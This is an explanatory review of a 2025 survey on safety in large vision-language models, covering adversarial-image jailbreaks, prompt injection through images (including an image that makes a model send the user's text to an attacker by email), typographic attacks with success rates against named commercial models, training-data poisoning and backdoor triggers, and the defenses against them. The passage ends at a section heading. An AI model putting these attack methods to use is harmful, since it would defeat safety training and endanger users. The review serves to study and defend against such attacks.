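# "A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models" by Mang Ye and colleagues (2025)

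## What the survey set out to do, and how it classifies the field

A large vision-language model (LVLM), often called a multimodal large language model, is a language model that also takes images as input. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-source LLaVA. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which researchers call safety alignment. Research since 2023 has shown that attackers can use images to get around this training. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) review attacks on LVLMs, defenses against them, and benchmarks that measure safety. They also run a small test of their own on Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

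Mang Ye, Xuankun Rong, Wenke Huang and Bo Du of Wuhan University wrote the survey with Nenghai Yu of the University of Science and Technology of China and Dacheng Tao of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They posted it as a preprint on 14 February 2025. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. The authors still cited it as a preprint in April 2026, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the same that August in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*.

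### From image to answer

An LVLM consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog and types "What breed is this?" The vision encoder, often a network called CLIP that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns the photo into vectors of numbers, typically one for each small patch. The connector (also called the projector) maps those vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, where every word in the vocabulary has a vector. The language model then processes the photo's vectors together with those for the question and predicts an answer one word at a time.

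*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes three common types of connector. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 use a linear projection. BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL use learnable queries, a set of trained vectors that extract from the image what the language model is likely to need. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS use cross-attention, in which extra layers give the language model access to the image vectors as it generates text, without adding those vectors to the sequence of words.

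The language model receives the photo as vectors, which need not match any words. This matters for safety because a filter that scans only the typed prompt cannot check the photo's content. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) write the whole path as a chain of functions: an encoder for each input, a fusion step that combines the results, and a decoder that produces the answer. Anyone who has the model's parameters can differentiate through the chain to calculate how a slight change to any pixel would change the probability of any word in the answer. A large share of the attacks in the survey use this quantity, called the gradient.

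### Why images weaken safety

One of the two reasons Ye and colleagues give concerns the input itself. A color image of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 numbers, and an attacker can shift each of them by an amount too small to see, check the gradient, and shift again. A text prompt consists of items from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between "dog" and "cat", so the attacker has to try out swaps. (Pixels are discrete too, with 256 levels per color, but the levels are fine enough for the search to work.) Liu and colleagues cite two results that show the scale of the problem. Xiangyu Qi's group estimated that an image attack takes about a twelfth of the computation of a text attack. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein misled OpenFlamingo with changes of at most one level out of 255 in some runs and four in others.

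The other reason is how LVLMs are trained. Developers turn a language model into an LVLM through visual instruction tuning, which trains it on images paired with questions and answers. They usually freeze the vision encoder and update only the connector and the language model. The encoder therefore gets no safety training, and the language model loses part of the safety training it had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Ye and colleagues write that the loss grows when developers update a larger share of the parameters.

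If this is right, an LVLM should be easier to attack even with text alone, and the evidence points that way. Liu and colleagues report that Haoqin Tu's group had more success with text attacks on LLaVA than on its underlying language models, and that Qi's group saw alignment weaken after they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an aligned text model, on LLaVA's instruction data. Such data may be part of the cause. Ye and colleagues describe work by Yongshuo Zong and others, who found harmful content in the tuning sets, though removing it only partly restored alignment.

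Liu and colleagues rightly list the ability of LVLMs to read text in images as a separate risk. A model that refuses a typed harmful instruction will often follow the same instruction when it appears as text in an image, which is called a typographic attack. This attack needs no gradient and does not depend on pixel values being continuous. Ye and colleagues cover several such attacks, but their explanation of the danger emphasizes continuous, high-dimensional input and so does not account for them. A more likely explanation is that developers did the safety training on typed text, and its effect did not carry over to the same words in images.

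### The classification

Ye and colleagues classify attacks and defenses by whether they take place during training, which sets a model's parameters, or during inference, when people use the finished model. They divide inference attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. They divide training attacks into label poisoning, which corrupts the descriptions or answers that go with training images, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input later sets off.

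| Part | Main division | Subdivisions, with the number of works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Inference phase | White-box (14), gray-box (7), black-box (7) |
| Attacks | Training phase | Label poisoning (2), backdoor triggers (5) |
| Defenses | Inference phase | Cleaning the input (5), adjusting the model's internal computation (5), checking the output (4), several stages at once (1) |
| Defenses | Training phase | Better data (5), better training methods (8) |
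| Evaluations | Tests of attack and defense methods | One benchmark (1) |
| Evaluations | Tests of models | Adversarial robustness (2), mixed attacks (10), harmless inputs that are harmful in combination (2) |

The entries add up to 78. Ye and colleagues count over 100 methods, presumably including works they cite but do not describe.

The levels of knowledge have formal definitions, which apply to defenders as well as attackers. For a model f with parameters θ and architecture A, each level is a set of things known:

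- White-box: the inputs x, the outputs y, θ, A, and the gradients of the loss.
- Gray-box: x, y and A, without θ or the gradients.
- Black-box: only pairs of an input and the model's output, (x, f(x)).

The white-box set, as printed, contains the gradient with respect to the parameters, which training uses, but an image attack needs the gradient with respect to the input. The discrepancy matters little, because anyone who has θ and A can compute either gradient.

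Ye and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's objective as well as by access, and they distinguish three objectives. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output and looks for a modified input x′ that minimizes L(f(x′), y_target), where the loss L measures the distance between the model's answer and the wanted one. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants output that safety training forbids. The survey formulates this as minimizing R(f(x)), where R represents how well the model's safety mechanisms hold up. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

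The printed formula for untargeted attacks looks like a mistake. It minimizes L(f(x′), y), where y is the correct answer, on the condition that f(x′) differs from y. Taken literally, it favors the wrong answer closest to the right one, such as "a tan dog" for "a brown dog". Untargeted attacks normally maximize the loss on the correct answer. Jain and colleagues give the usual form, which maximizes L(f(x + δ), y) over perturbations δ whose size stays within a small bound ε. Ye and colleagues also describe perturbations that maximize the loss in their prose. They may have combined the usual form with another textbook version, in which the attacker minimizes the size of the change on the condition that the answer is wrong. Their formulas also set no limit on the change, so an attacker could replace the whole image.

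Targeted attacks and jailbreaks are also less distinct than their separate formulas suggest. Ye and colleagues classify a well-known white-box attack by Qi's group as a jailbreak rather than a targeted attack. Yet the formula they give for it minimizes the loss on a fixed set of outputs, which is the targeted objective with harmful outputs as the targets.

### Earlier and later surveys

Ye and colleagues compare their work with seven surveys from 2024 and find most of them narrow. Three deal only with jailbreaks, one deals mainly with image inputs, one covers attacks on vision tasks in general, and one emphasizes attacks over defenses and evaluation. They call the seventh, by Liu and colleagues, concise and basic. They conclude that their survey is the first comprehensive review of attacks, defenses and evaluations together.

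That is true only if the emphasis falls on "comprehensive". Liu and colleagues had already organized a conference paper around evaluation, attack and defense, and had divided defenses into inference-time and training-time ones. Their paper was much smaller, with 14 attacks, 5 defenses and 8 datasets in its tables. *Large Vision-Language Model Security*, a survey that Wang, Fang and colleagues published in December 2024, is missing from the comparison. Li and colleagues' own table has an entry, apparently for this survey, that lists it as covering attacks, defenses and evaluation. A third candidate is *Safety at Scale* by Ma and colleagues (2025), which covers LVLMs alongside text models, image generators and agents. Its first version was posted only twelve days before the survey by Ye and colleagues, who can't be faulted for omitting it.

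Claims like this are common in surveys. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, compare ten surveys in a table, and only their own has a tick in every column. The ten do not include the survey by Ye and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also mark a 2024 survey by Jin and others as lacking evaluation methods, but Ye and colleagues say it covers jailbreak evaluation.

The surveys of 2026 classify the field differently. Chen and colleagues cover only jailbreaks and sort them by technique. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, separating those on the correctness of answers (20 works), on safety training (21), on the model's ability to follow its proper instructions (14) and on the training process (11), with one work in two groups. Li and colleagues sort by where the combination of image and text goes wrong. In their first class, an error from one corrupted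 input spreads through the model. In "modality misalignment", the vectors for an image and a text no longer correspond, for instance because an attacker has moved an image's vector close to that of a harmful concept. "Fused safety risks" come from inputs that look benign separately but trigger harm together.

Li and colleagues list Ye and colleagues' survey among those that "largely adopt uni-modal taxonomies", meaning that the same headings would serve for a text-only model. This is mostly fair, since phase and access have nothing to do with images, and the survey separates attacks on one input from attacks on both only a level further down, under white-box and gray-box. But the categories in Li and colleagues' alternative overlap. They list an attack called Jailbreak in Pieces under corrupted single inputs, then use it to illustrate misalignment.

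### Sorting by access

Grouping attacks by the attacker's access to the model obscures whether the user is the attacker or the victim, most clearly with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something forbidden, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim, who unknowingly shows the model an image containing someone else's hidden instructions. Ye and colleagues list a prompt injection attack by Eugene Bagdasaryan and others under white-box attacks on a single input, a few lines after the jailbreak by Qi's group, because both methods use gradients to alter an image.

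Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for nearly opposite defenses. The model should refuse a user who attempts a jailbreak, but if an image contains an injected instruction, it should ignore that instruction and do what the user asked, since refusing would leave the user without an answer. A filter for harmful text may also miss the injected instruction, which can be innocuous in itself. The survey's three attack objectives don't distinguish injections from other attacks, because Bagdasaryan's attack is labeled targeted and untargeted, just as a plain misclassification attack is. This gap is odd, given that Ye and colleagues fault an earlier survey for omitting prompt injection. Liu and colleagues had already closed it in 2024 by adding an "Attacker" column to their table of 14 attacks, in which they assign ten to users, three to third parties, and one to both.

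There is still a good case for sorting by access. Developers can use it to see which attacks to expect. A company that publishes its model's parameters has to plan for white-box attacks, which are mostly not a concern if it only sells access to a closed model. Sorting by access also helps readers avoid comparing results from different kinds of attack. White-box results show roughly the worst case, whereas the 22% success rate that Yinpeng Dong's group reached against Google's Bard came from a transfer attack, which used images built on other models. Because Ye and colleagues apply the same scale to defenders, a business that rents a model can also see that it could add a safety prompt but could not adjust the model's internal activations.

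The gray-box category is the weakest part of the classification. The survey formally defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows the target's architecture. Yet Ye and colleagues include the attack on Bard, which they call a black-box model, and an attack by Yunqing Zhao and others on systems to which Zhao and colleagues say the adversary had only black-box access. Jailbreak in Pieces also fits the definition badly, because it requires full access to the vision encoder and none to the language model. In all three attacks, the attacker computes an image on an openly available encoder and hopes that it works on the target. Jain and colleagues define gray-box more usefully as knowledge of some components, which suits models that companies assemble from public and private parts.

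Jain and colleagues also classify attacks by level of access in their survey, alongside the attacker's goal. They count 36 black-box works, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 mixed. Their grid crosses four goals with three levels of access, and all twelve cells contain at least one published attack, so knowing how much access an attack needs is not enough to identify its goal.

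## Attacks through images and training data, 2023 to 2026

### Images optimized against a known model

The first attacks, in 2023, relied on full access to an open model. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, took a small set of hateful sentences y₁ to yₘ and searched for an image x that makes the model as likely as possible to write them:

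minimize Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), over all images x in B

Here p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces sentence yᵢ given the image x. B is the set of images the attacker allows, such as those that differ from an ordinary photo by at most 16 of the 255 color levels at any point. The attacker then submits the finished image together with any harmful request. The formula maximizes the probability of whole sentences. Ye and colleagues print the same formula but wrongly describe it as minimizing the log-probability of a "target class".

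Qi and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on 40 harmful requests paired with their images and judged the answers by hand. Even with an ordinary photo, the model complied with 50% of the requests about violence and crime and 26% of those for attacks on identity groups. An adversarial image with no limit on its pixels raised these rates to 84% and 79%. The rise on violence is surprising because the sentences used to make the image were only derogatory remarks. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a new task by optimizing its input without changing its parameters. By analogy, a few examples of harmful text would be enough to adapt the model to harmful behavior in general.

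Whether an altered image looks odd matters a great deal when the victim is an honest user who found it somewhere, but not when the user is a jailbreaker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) studied attacks on honest users by trying to make the open model OpenFlamingo caption photos with a message chosen by the attacker. With changes of at most one color level, a short message about resetting a password appeared for 52% of the photos, and with changes of up to four levels it appeared for all of them. A longer false claim about vaccination appeared for 4% of photos at the one-level limit and 84% at the four-level limit. Ruining the caption was much easier than controlling it. After 100 optimization steps at the one-level limit, a standard score for caption quality fell to 19, compared with about 84 for unmodified photos, while the chosen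 message appeared for only 12% of photos.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, turned these attacks into a general method. They add up the loss over thousands of ordinary user prompts, so that one image produces the wanted behavior whatever the user types. They tested it on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. With changes to the image limited to eight color levels, the model output an exact sentence in 99% of tests, sent the user's text to the attacker through an email command in 73%, and complied with harmful requests in 92%. At two levels, the rates were 0%, 0% and 8%. They also tested a text attack that appends optimized words to the prompt, which achieved 82% on harmful requests but only 13.5% on the exact sentence and 0% on the email command. These results suggest that the advantage of images is more in controlling the output precisely than in breaking refusals.

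For behaviors that are hard to specify through example answers, Bailey and colleagues optimize an image to make the model's word probabilities match those it has under a typed prompt, such as one stating that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. The best image made 85% of answers consistent with the false fact, but there was no limit on how much its pixels could change. When each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels, the rate was 10%. They claim in their abstract that all their attacks succeed more than 80% of the time and need "only small image perturbations", but this attack did not achieve both.

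In 2024, researchers used the same method for different objectives. Ye and colleagues describe images that delay the marker that ends a model's answer, so the model keeps writing and wastes computation. Other images suppress step-by-step reasoning. An attack called Universal Master Key optimizes an image and a text suffix together.

### Prompt injection through images

The survey's main example of prompt injection is *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). The attacker optimizes an image to make the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply, using a set of plausible questions because the attacker can't know what the user will ask. Chatbots feed the earlier conversation back into the model with each new question, so the instruction stays in the input and affects later answers. The model can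 still answer questions about the image correctly.

Ye and colleagues write that this attack makes the model "lose its safety mechanisms" in later turns, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not show that. They gave examples on LLaVA-7B and PandaGPT-7B without reporting success rates or measuring refusals. Most of the injected instructions were innocuous, such as talking like a pirate, though one was to tell the user how to burn down a house. The attack was also easy to notice because the instruction appeared in the first reply. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) avoids this by using images that steer the style or slant of an answer without making the model print the instruction. In one example, MiniGPT-4 refused a typed instruction to talk like a certain character but followed the same instruction when it was encoded in an image.

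Injection is more dangerous when the model can act for the user. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that analyzes screenshots and an attacker who controls one picture on a web page. A square covering 7% of the screenshot, always in the same place, produced the exact sentence in 95% of tests but the email command in only 4%. A square covering about 20% raised the email rate to 92%. When the position varied, the square had to cover about half the screenshot to force the sentence reliably, and the email command then failed every time. An attacker who could not predict the page layout would have struggled against this 2023 model, at least with optimized pixels. Attacks that use readable text probably depend much less on exact position.

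By October 2026, researchers treated injection through images as an established technique. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) uses it to extract documents from the private collection that a model searches for its answers, and does not claim to have invented it. The paper also points out that the filters companies deploy against prompt injection, such as classifiers that detect instructions, examine text and not pixels. Such a filter can't catch an instruction that exists only in a screenshot unless another component first converts the image to text.

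### Attacks through the vision encoder

A company may keep its language model secret but still use a public vision encoder such as CLIP. Yunqing Zhao's group exploited this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). As Li and colleagues describe the method, the attacker alters an image until the encoder's vector for it is close to the vector for a target text or a picture of the target. A model that relies on a similar encoder then tends to describe the target instead of what a person would see in the image. In another variant, the attacker queries the model and adjusts the image to bring the model's answers closer to the target text.

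Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried to inject prompts by making an image's vectors match those of a typed prompt inside the language model. They failed, and Bailey and colleagues informally confirmed the failure. The image encoder and the language model's word embeddings come from different networks, and their vectors occupy different regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap. An attacker can avoid the gap by matching one image to another, since both go through the same encoder.

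*Jailbreak in Pieces* uses this workaround to break refusals. It splits a harmful request into harmless typed text and an image that supplies the forbidden subject. The image x looks innocuous but is altered to minimize ‖E(x) − H‖, where E is the encoder and H is the vector of harmful content, such as a picture of a forbidden object or of harmful text. The typed text contains little that would trigger refusals learned from safety training on text. Ye and colleagues report a high success rate but give no figure, and their table lists LLaVA as the target.

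The 2023 attack on Google's Bard also used public encoders as stand-ins, and it made Bard misdescribe 22% of the images. Ye and colleagues call the success rates against other commercial models "similarly high", which overstates them.

### Why some attack images transfer and others do not

Results on whether attack images transfer between models appear to conflict, largely because researchers measure different things. Bailey and colleagues found no transfer. Images they optimized on LLaVA never produced the exact target sentence on BLIP-2, another open model, and images they optimized on BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. An image they optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in 0% on BLIP-2.

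Qi and colleagues had more success with a looser measure, the share of answers containing any toxic text. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised that share on InstructBLIP from 34% to 58%, but the two models are closely related, since both are built on the language model Vicuna. On LLaVA, which is built on a different language model, the best transferred image raised the share from 9% to 21%, while an image made for LLaVA itself raised it to 52%. Even these transfer figures overstate the attack's typical success, because Qi and colleagues report the strongest of several images for each pair of models.

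Bailey later joined Rylan Schaeffer and others in a study that reported *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Newer work has not clearly overturned that result. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 methods, including AnyAttack, that improve the transfer or scale of perturbed images, but they group both with attacks that distort what the model perceives and treat jailbreaks separately. *Chain of Attack* (2024) tested transferred images on five models, including LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes. Larger models resisted better, and attackers could make them give an unrelated answer much more easily than a chosen one.

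It is easy to make a model describe an image wrongly, since almost any change in the encoder's vectors will do it. Bailey and colleagues also distinguish attacks that change the data in an image from attacks that hide instructions in it. If an encoder represents an altered picture as a cat, any model with a similar encoder will also represent it as a cat. A hidden instruction has to make a particular language model behave in a particular way, and how the vectors do that probably depends on that model's connector and parameters. Nobody has shown this conclusively, but it fits the results. It would also explain why *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which breaks refusals by changing the data, needs access only to the encoder. If this is right, hidden instructions are the part that is hard to transfer, and an attacker who doesn't need them may still be able to break refusals on an unfamiliar model.

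### Text and scenes in images

Every capable model extracts readable text from images in the same way. FigStep, which Yichen Gong's group introduced in 2023, presents a harmful instruction as a picture of text and adds a harmless typed request to complete it. Like other typographic attacks, it needs no gradients, but it works only if the target model can read text in images. In July 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to inject instructions into LLaVA and PandaGPT through visible text, without success. Later models read far better, which makes them more useful and easier to attack this way.

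In 2024 other groups used flowcharts, pictures of fictional villains, and disguised words that the model has to restore. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep, five other earlier attacks and a new one of its own, S3TA, on eight models, using harmful requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. The table gives each attack's success rate from November 2026, in percent, as an average over all eight models and for the three commercial ones.

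| Attack | What the image shows | Average | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-related image | A picture on the topic of the request | 19.0 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 10.8 |
| VisCRA | A picture that calls for chained reasoning | 35.5 | 3.6 | 31.0 | 3.4 |
| FC-Attack | A flowchart | 38.9 | 20.3 | 49.3 | 10.5 |
| FigStep | The instruction as text | 40.0 | 21.3 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
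| MML | Disguised content for the model to restore | 62.2 | 49.0 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| Contextual Image Attack | A coherent scene around the request | 65.1 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 46.7 |
| S3TA | An activity in progress | 71.2 | 71.0 | 54.8 | 49.6 |

FigStep, by then three years old, still worked on a third of the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the five open models, its rate ranged from 28% on Qwen3-VL-8B to 72% on MiniCPM-V 4.5. The averages hide large differences between models. MML succeeded on nearly every request to Gemini 3.5 Flash and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5, so a ranking of attacks on one model is little help in predicting the ranking on another. These rates may not hold for the stronger models that the developers of the three commercial models also sell.

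Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether attacks succeeded. On a sample of 50 answers, its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of cases. It rated 72% of the attacks as successful, compared with 80% for the human majority.

### The forecast of a shift to black-box attacks

Ye and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that research would move toward black-box attacks, which need less computation and no knowledge of the model. Their table does not show this shift yet, since six of its seven black-box works and twelve of its fourteen white-box works are dated 2024.

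Black-box works make up 55% of the 2026 count by Jain and colleagues, compared with 25% of the inference attacks that Ye and colleagues list. Much of the difference may come from Ye and colleagues' loose use of "gray-box", since counting their seven gray-box works as black-box raises their share to 50%. The shares are also hard to compare because Jain and colleagues include audio and poisoned training data and leave out unreviewed preprints.

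The forecast seems right about attacks on commercial models, which researchers now run and which support it better. Wu and colleagues tested all seven of their attacks on closed models, whose gradients outsiders cannot compute. But there is little evidence that white-box research is fading. Wu and colleagues cite new optimization-based jailbreaks from 2025, and they used gradient-optimized images on three open models to study how different attacks affect a model's internal safety signals.

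### Poisoned training data

Developers train LVLMs on huge numbers of images and captions, many of them from the web, where an attacker can plant some. In *Shadowcast*, an attack from 2024, the attacker slightly alters a correctly captioned picture of one person so that the vision encoder produces a vector similar to that of a different person. A model trained on such pairs learns to connect the second person's face with text about the first. In Ye and colleagues' example, the model identifies Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They classify the attack as label poisoning, which is misleading because the caption matches what a human checker would see. They report that the attack works across different models and prompts and survives image compression.

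*ImgTrojan*, also from 2024, replaces a picture's caption with a jailbreak prompt and leaves the picture unchanged. After training, an attacker can use the picture in place of the typed prompt. Ye and colleagues report that a single poisoned pair gave a success rate of 50%. They don't give the size of the training set, which matters because one pair has much more influence among a few thousand examples than among millions. This attack too fits awkwardly under label poisoning, because the picture triggers a behavior that the attacker planted in training, which is how the survey defines a backdoor.

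Most of the backdoor attacks in the survey use a digital trigger, such as a faint pattern in the image. In TrojVLM, the trigger makes the model insert the attacker's chosen text into an otherwise accurate description. VLOOD does not require access to the original training data. The MABA study found that backdoors carry over better to new kinds of images when the trigger does not depend on the subject matter.

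*BadVLMDriver* (2024) targets a driving system that uses an LVLM to interpret the road. Its trigger is a physical object, such as a sign, that the car's camera picks up. After training, the attacker needs no access to the car's software, and the camera image contains no artificial noise for a filter to detect. Ye and colleagues give no success rate for the attack.

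## Defenses at use and in training, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the defenses that Ye and colleagues list date from 2024, a year after the first attacks on large vision-language models. About half are applied when a model is in use, and the rest during training.

### Cleaning the input and checking the output

AdaShield changes only the prompt, putting a safety instruction before the user's request so that the model applies the safety training it already has. The instruction can be the same for every request, or a second model can write one, test it on harmful inputs and refine it. Ye and colleagues describe the method as "defense prompt injection", meaning that the defender inserts a prompt, not that the method stops prompt injection attacks.

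SmoothVLM defends against adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker has optimized. It adapts randomized smoothing, in which a defender adds random noise to copies of an input and combines the model's answers. A patch depends on exact pixel values, so noise tends to break it while leaving the subject of the image recognizable. Ye and colleagues report that SmoothVLM cut the success rate of patch attacks on two leading LVLMs to below 5% and recovered up to 95% of the content of harmless images. SmoothVLM is unlikely to help against FigStep, because FigStep's text stays readable under moderate noise.

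ECSO checks the output by having the model judge whether its own answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmful, the model writes a caption for the image and answers again from the caption and the typed question alone. This second attempt involves only text, which the model's safety training covers. Captions lose detail, but ECSO uses them only when the model has flagged its first answer, so the model still sees the image for most ordinary requests.

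A separate experiment shows why replacing the image works. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) posed 1,110 harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, each with a harmless picture that was not needed to answer it. The model answered 61.5% of them unsafely. The rate fell to 5.5% when captions replaced the pictures, and to 1.9% with the questions alone. With a blank image it was still 56.9%, so the presence of an image weakened refusal almost regardless of what it showed.

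### Correcting the model's internal states

Liu and colleagues explain this through hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the language model computes. They plotted the hidden states for inputs with and without images and found two separate clusters. The language model learned to refuse on text, so they argue that an image moves the input out of the region where refusal works. Their defense, CMRM, tries to move it back:

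h* = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_image is the hidden state for the user's full input, h_text is the state for the text alone, and h_blank is the state for the text with a meaningless image, either blank or covered in noise. The difference h_text − h_blank estimates the effect of having an image at all, and α sets how much of it to undo. The image must be meaningless because, if the user's own image were used and α were 1, the two image terms would cancel and leave h_text, so the picture would have no effect. Ye and colleagues' summary mistakenly describes h_blank as the state for an ordinary text-image input.

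One version of CMRM computes the difference separately for each request. The other collects the differences over a whole dataset and extracts a single correction for each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. On the harmful questions above, the dataset version cut LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 5.4%, and the per-request version cut them to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, fell by about two points with either version.

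The final printed formula for CMRM subtracts h_text − h_blank, although the derivation requires adding it. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which would remove the shift that all the inputs share, and the formula does not show whether Liu and colleagues skip that step. Anyone who reimplements CMRM has to settle both points, and the choices could change the results.

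### Safety through training

The most direct training defense is to add the safety examples that visual instruction tuning lacks. Yongshuo Zong's group built VLGuard, a set of images and instructions with safe responses, and Ye and colleagues report that training on it made every model the group tested less harmful. When Liu and colleagues compared CMRM with VLGuard, two versions of VLGuard training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe answers to 2.0% and 0.2%, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 79 to about 88.

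FARE, developed by Schlarmann and others after his earlier attack had put false captions on photos, protects the vision encoder. During training, an algorithm searches for small pixel changes that move an image's vector as far as possible, and the encoder learns to keep the vector close to that of the unaltered image. The method needs no labels. Since the vectors for ordinary images change little, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing LVLM without retraining the rest. But FARE only makes the encoder represent images faithfully, so the representation of a FigStep image still contains the harmful instruction.

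TGA tries to make the language model treat a picture like a description of it. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, blood, alcohol and similar subjects, generated a caption for each, and asked three LVLMs to describe the content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful response to 87% of the gun captions but only 6% of the gun pictures. Describing a picture of a gun or a bottle is hardly dangerous, so the experiment is better evidence of inconsistency between text and images than of harm.

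The language model underlying Qwen-VL-Chat scored 86% on the same captions, almost exactly the same as the LVLM, and the other two models also scored close to their underlying language models. This differs from the earlier evidence that visual tuning erodes safety on text. In these three models, most of the effect of safety training on text survived, so the main problem seems to be that the training never covered images.

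To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers at which words such as "sorry" gain the most probability over the previous layer. Hiding the harmful words at these layers disrupted refusal more than hiding them elsewhere. They also found that the hidden states for a picture and its caption diverge at these layers. TGA therefore adds a term to the training loss that pushes an image's hidden states closer to its caption's than to those of a related text retrieved from a collection. Xu and colleagues report that this extended refusal to images without any safety training on images.

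### Testing the shift explanation

CMRM and TGA both assume that images shift a model's hidden states away from the region where refusal works. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on requests whose text is openly harmful. In the middle and later layers, a simple classifier could separate the hidden states of harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. If the image had kept the model from detecting the harm, the jailbreaks should have resembled harmless requests. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

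For each layer, they then calculated the direction d from the average state of refused requests to the average state of jailbreaks. The harmful part of an image's effect is s = Δh · d, where Δh is the total change in the hidden state when the image is added. Pushing the states of refused requests along d turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, which is good evidence that the direction affects refusal and is not just correlated with it. Their defense, JRS-Rem, subtracts s·d only if s exceeds a fifth of the length of Δh. It keeps the rest of the shift, which includes information about what the picture shows.

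Wei and colleagues compared it with older defenses on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates (in percent) for three sets of openly harmful requests, and accuracy on ScienceQA. Each harmful request comes with an image that combines a related picture and harmful keywords.

| Defense | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 64.0 |
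| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 57.8 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 45.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 64.0 |

CMRM helped little on two of the three sets and lowered the model's ScienceQA score by 19 points, compared with two points in its developers' own test of the same model. Wei and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and a different correction strength could explain part of the gap. CMRM did much better on another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, cutting attack success on the same MM-SafetyBench requests from 73.1% to 12.3%. Still, the results suggest that removing the whole shift is too crude, because it also removes information the model needs.

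The explanation accounts less well for cases where the typed text is harmless and the danger comes from the image. In a pilot test, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm but to only 53.3% when the image did. In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures they examined, the model overlooked the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part, for instance by identifying a firearm, but raised no safety concern.

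They also tested ShiftDC, a 2025 method that, like CMRM, corrects the shift an image causes. On Qwen3-VL-8B it improved three of eight safety results and worsened five. On one set, where the image and text were each harmless on their own, attack success rose from 57% to 86%. One likely reason is that ShiftDC moves the hidden state toward that of the text alone, which can restore a refusal only if the model would have refused the text alone. When the text is harmless, the correction moves the model toward answering. This can't be the whole reason, since ShiftDC also worsened results on two sets with harmful text.

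Xiao and colleagues instead transfer the internal signal that harmful text produces. Their method, SRT, averages the model's hidden states for harmful text that it refuses and for risky image-text pairs that it answers, then takes the difference between the two averages. They refine this direction so that it has little effect on harmless requests, then add it to the model's hidden states. On SIUO, a test in which image and text are harmless separately but not together, SRT reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses from 47% to 20%. The model's score on MME, a general test, fell by one point out of 2,390. Its score on MM-Vet, another general test, stayed at about 65, but this is weaker evidence that SRT preserves usefulness, because the MM-Vet questions were the harmless examples used to refine the direction.

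Images shift hidden states in ways that weaken refusal, but this better explains why models comply with harmful text accompanied by an image than why they comply when the image itself conveys the harm. TGA suits a picture of a weapon, because a caption would name the weapon. It should help less when image and text are harmful only in combination, since an accurate caption of a harmless picture gives the model no reason to refuse.

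### Reinforcement learning and SafeGRPO

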